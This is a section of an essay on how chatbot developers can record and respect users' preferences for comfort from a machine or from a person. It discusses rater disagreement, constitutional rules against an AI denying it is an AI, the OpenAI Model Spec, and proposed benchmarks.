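### Remembering what each user wants

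A user could tell a chatbot, "When I'm upset, help me reach a person," or "Please don't keep telling me to call my friends." If the system saved that request, it wouldn't have to infer the preference from thousands of clicks.

For the raters who were split between penalties of 0 and 6, the AI's reply is worth 6 to the first half and nothing to the second, while the friend's reply is worth 4 to everyone. If the system always comforts people itself, the average value is 3. If it always sends them to a friend, the average is 4. If it asks each person what they want and acts on the answer, the average is 5. A system that treats everyone the same way can't match this, however much data the developer collects about the average user.

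Parts of this already exist, such as Koko's opt-out, although that changed the service without training a model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now covers remembered preferences more generally. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 29, 2026 version adds a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

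The subsection also limits how far a model should go. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of the changes by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises it as saying that models should adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. These limits suit source preferences well. A man who wants his brother's comfort probably doesn't want his brother's help with a spreadsheet. If he asks the chatbot for a few kind words at three in the morning, that request should count for more than what he said in March.

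The system has to protect the record, because a saved wish for human company may reveal that someone is lonely. It also needs a default for the many people who will never state a preference, and a way to check whether old answers still hold, because preferences change. The record belongs to the user, in this case Daniel, so it wouldn't contain Ruth's wish for his own words unless he mentioned it.

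A model may remember a preference without acting on it. Someone who has asked for help reaching people may give a thumbs-up to a warm reply that ignores the request, and training on those ratings would teach the model to ignore such requests. To prevent this, the developer could show raters the stated preference and ask which reply respects it. This is easier to answer than which reply is better, because raters don't need to share the preference.

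### Writing the rule down

Developers can also write down how a system should behave and train it to comply. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that in one such method, constitutional AI, people choose the principles and an AI model uses them to rank replies. A rule can protect an interest that the ratings miss. For example, a rule could forbid a chatbot from pretending to be human even if users gave it higher ratings for doing so.

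Anthropic has such a rule for Claude. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage under which Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The passage also forbids deceiving people into thinking they are talking with a person, which covers someone who never thinks to ask.

The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The guidance doesn't cover someone who has plenty of friends and would still rather confide in a machine, although the test of reflection suggests respecting that choice.

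OpenAI's Model Spec approaches the problem through human agency, one of the five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. A model can point out things the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. So if a user seems lonely, the chatbot could ask whether he would like to talk to someone he knows, but it should not withhold comfort because it predicts that he will one day wish he had called a friend.

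A rule against claiming to be human is fairly easy to enforce, because a judge can usually find a violation in the transcript. Guidance on dependence is harder to apply, because one person may welcome a suggestion to call a sister, while another finds it tiresome.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as their documents describe. Anthropic promises to report where Claude falls short of the constitution. OpenAI has published early results on how well its models followed an older version of the Model Spec, and these showed both progress and areas for improvement.

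The closest published test is a benchmark for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced it after an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and says the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. But that figure covers sensitive conversations in general, not just reliance. A model could also do well on the benchmark and still ignore a calm user who had asked to hear from a person.

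A test of source preferences could use sets of conversations that differ in only one sentence. In the first version the user asks for help reaching a person, in the second they ask the chatbot not to send them to anyone, and in the third they express no preference. Human judges would check whether the model's reply changed in the right way. A model that treated everybody as lonely and always suggested calling a friend would pass the first version but fail the second.

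### Whose judgement should decide?

These methods all rely on human judgements, and developers have to decide what to do when raters disagree with them or with one another. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Under *evidence*, raters help the designers learn something, such as whether a medical answer is correct or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters has a right to decide, and the designers should follow its decision even if they disagree.

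Training should treat most stated preferences about source as evidence of what the person wants, because whether someone wants comfort from a machine is a fact about that person. The user normally knows this best. Other people's answers can help a developer choose a default, but they shouldn't override what the user has said.

Coyne argues that when raters' answers are used as evidence of people's preferences, a developer shouldn't remove raters who disagree with the designers or treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. The developer should also record the share who gave each answer, not just the majority view. If 60% want a person and 40% want a machine, a developer who keeps only the majority view treats the 40% as mistaken about what they want.

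Extension would be a poor way to decide who should comfort whom. The designers have no special knowledge of this, and their company may profit when people come back to the chatbot. Coyne thinks extension does suit matters of style, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. It also suits a ban on claiming to be human, which a company should keep even if most raters enjoy the pretence.

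Giving a panel authority makes more sense when people's interests conflict. For example, a developer might have to decide whether a chatbot that drafts condolence notes should encourage senders to mention its help. Daniel, who sends a note, may not want to mention the chatbot, while Ruth, who receives the note, may want to know, and only Daniel gives the developer feedback. A representative panel would include both senders and recipients, and could settle on a policy that neither group would choose alone. Coyne's argument requires the company to accept the panel's decision, because a panel that the company could overrule would only be giving advice.

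Coyne mainly recommends splitting judgements into separate questions and answering each with the method that suits it. For a message of comfort, a developer could ask whether the words are kind and clear, whether the message is honest about who wrote it, and whether the user wanted it from a machine. At present, a vague instruction to pick the better reply leaves each rater to decide which of these questions matter, and the developer can't tell afterwards which ones they chose.

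Asking separate questions costs more, and Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open how much each answer should count. Comparing replies with and without source labels partly solves this for source preferences, because it measures the penalty for a source in the same units as quality. If a user's penalty for machine replies is 3 points, she prefers a machine's reply to a friend's only when it is more than 3 points better.
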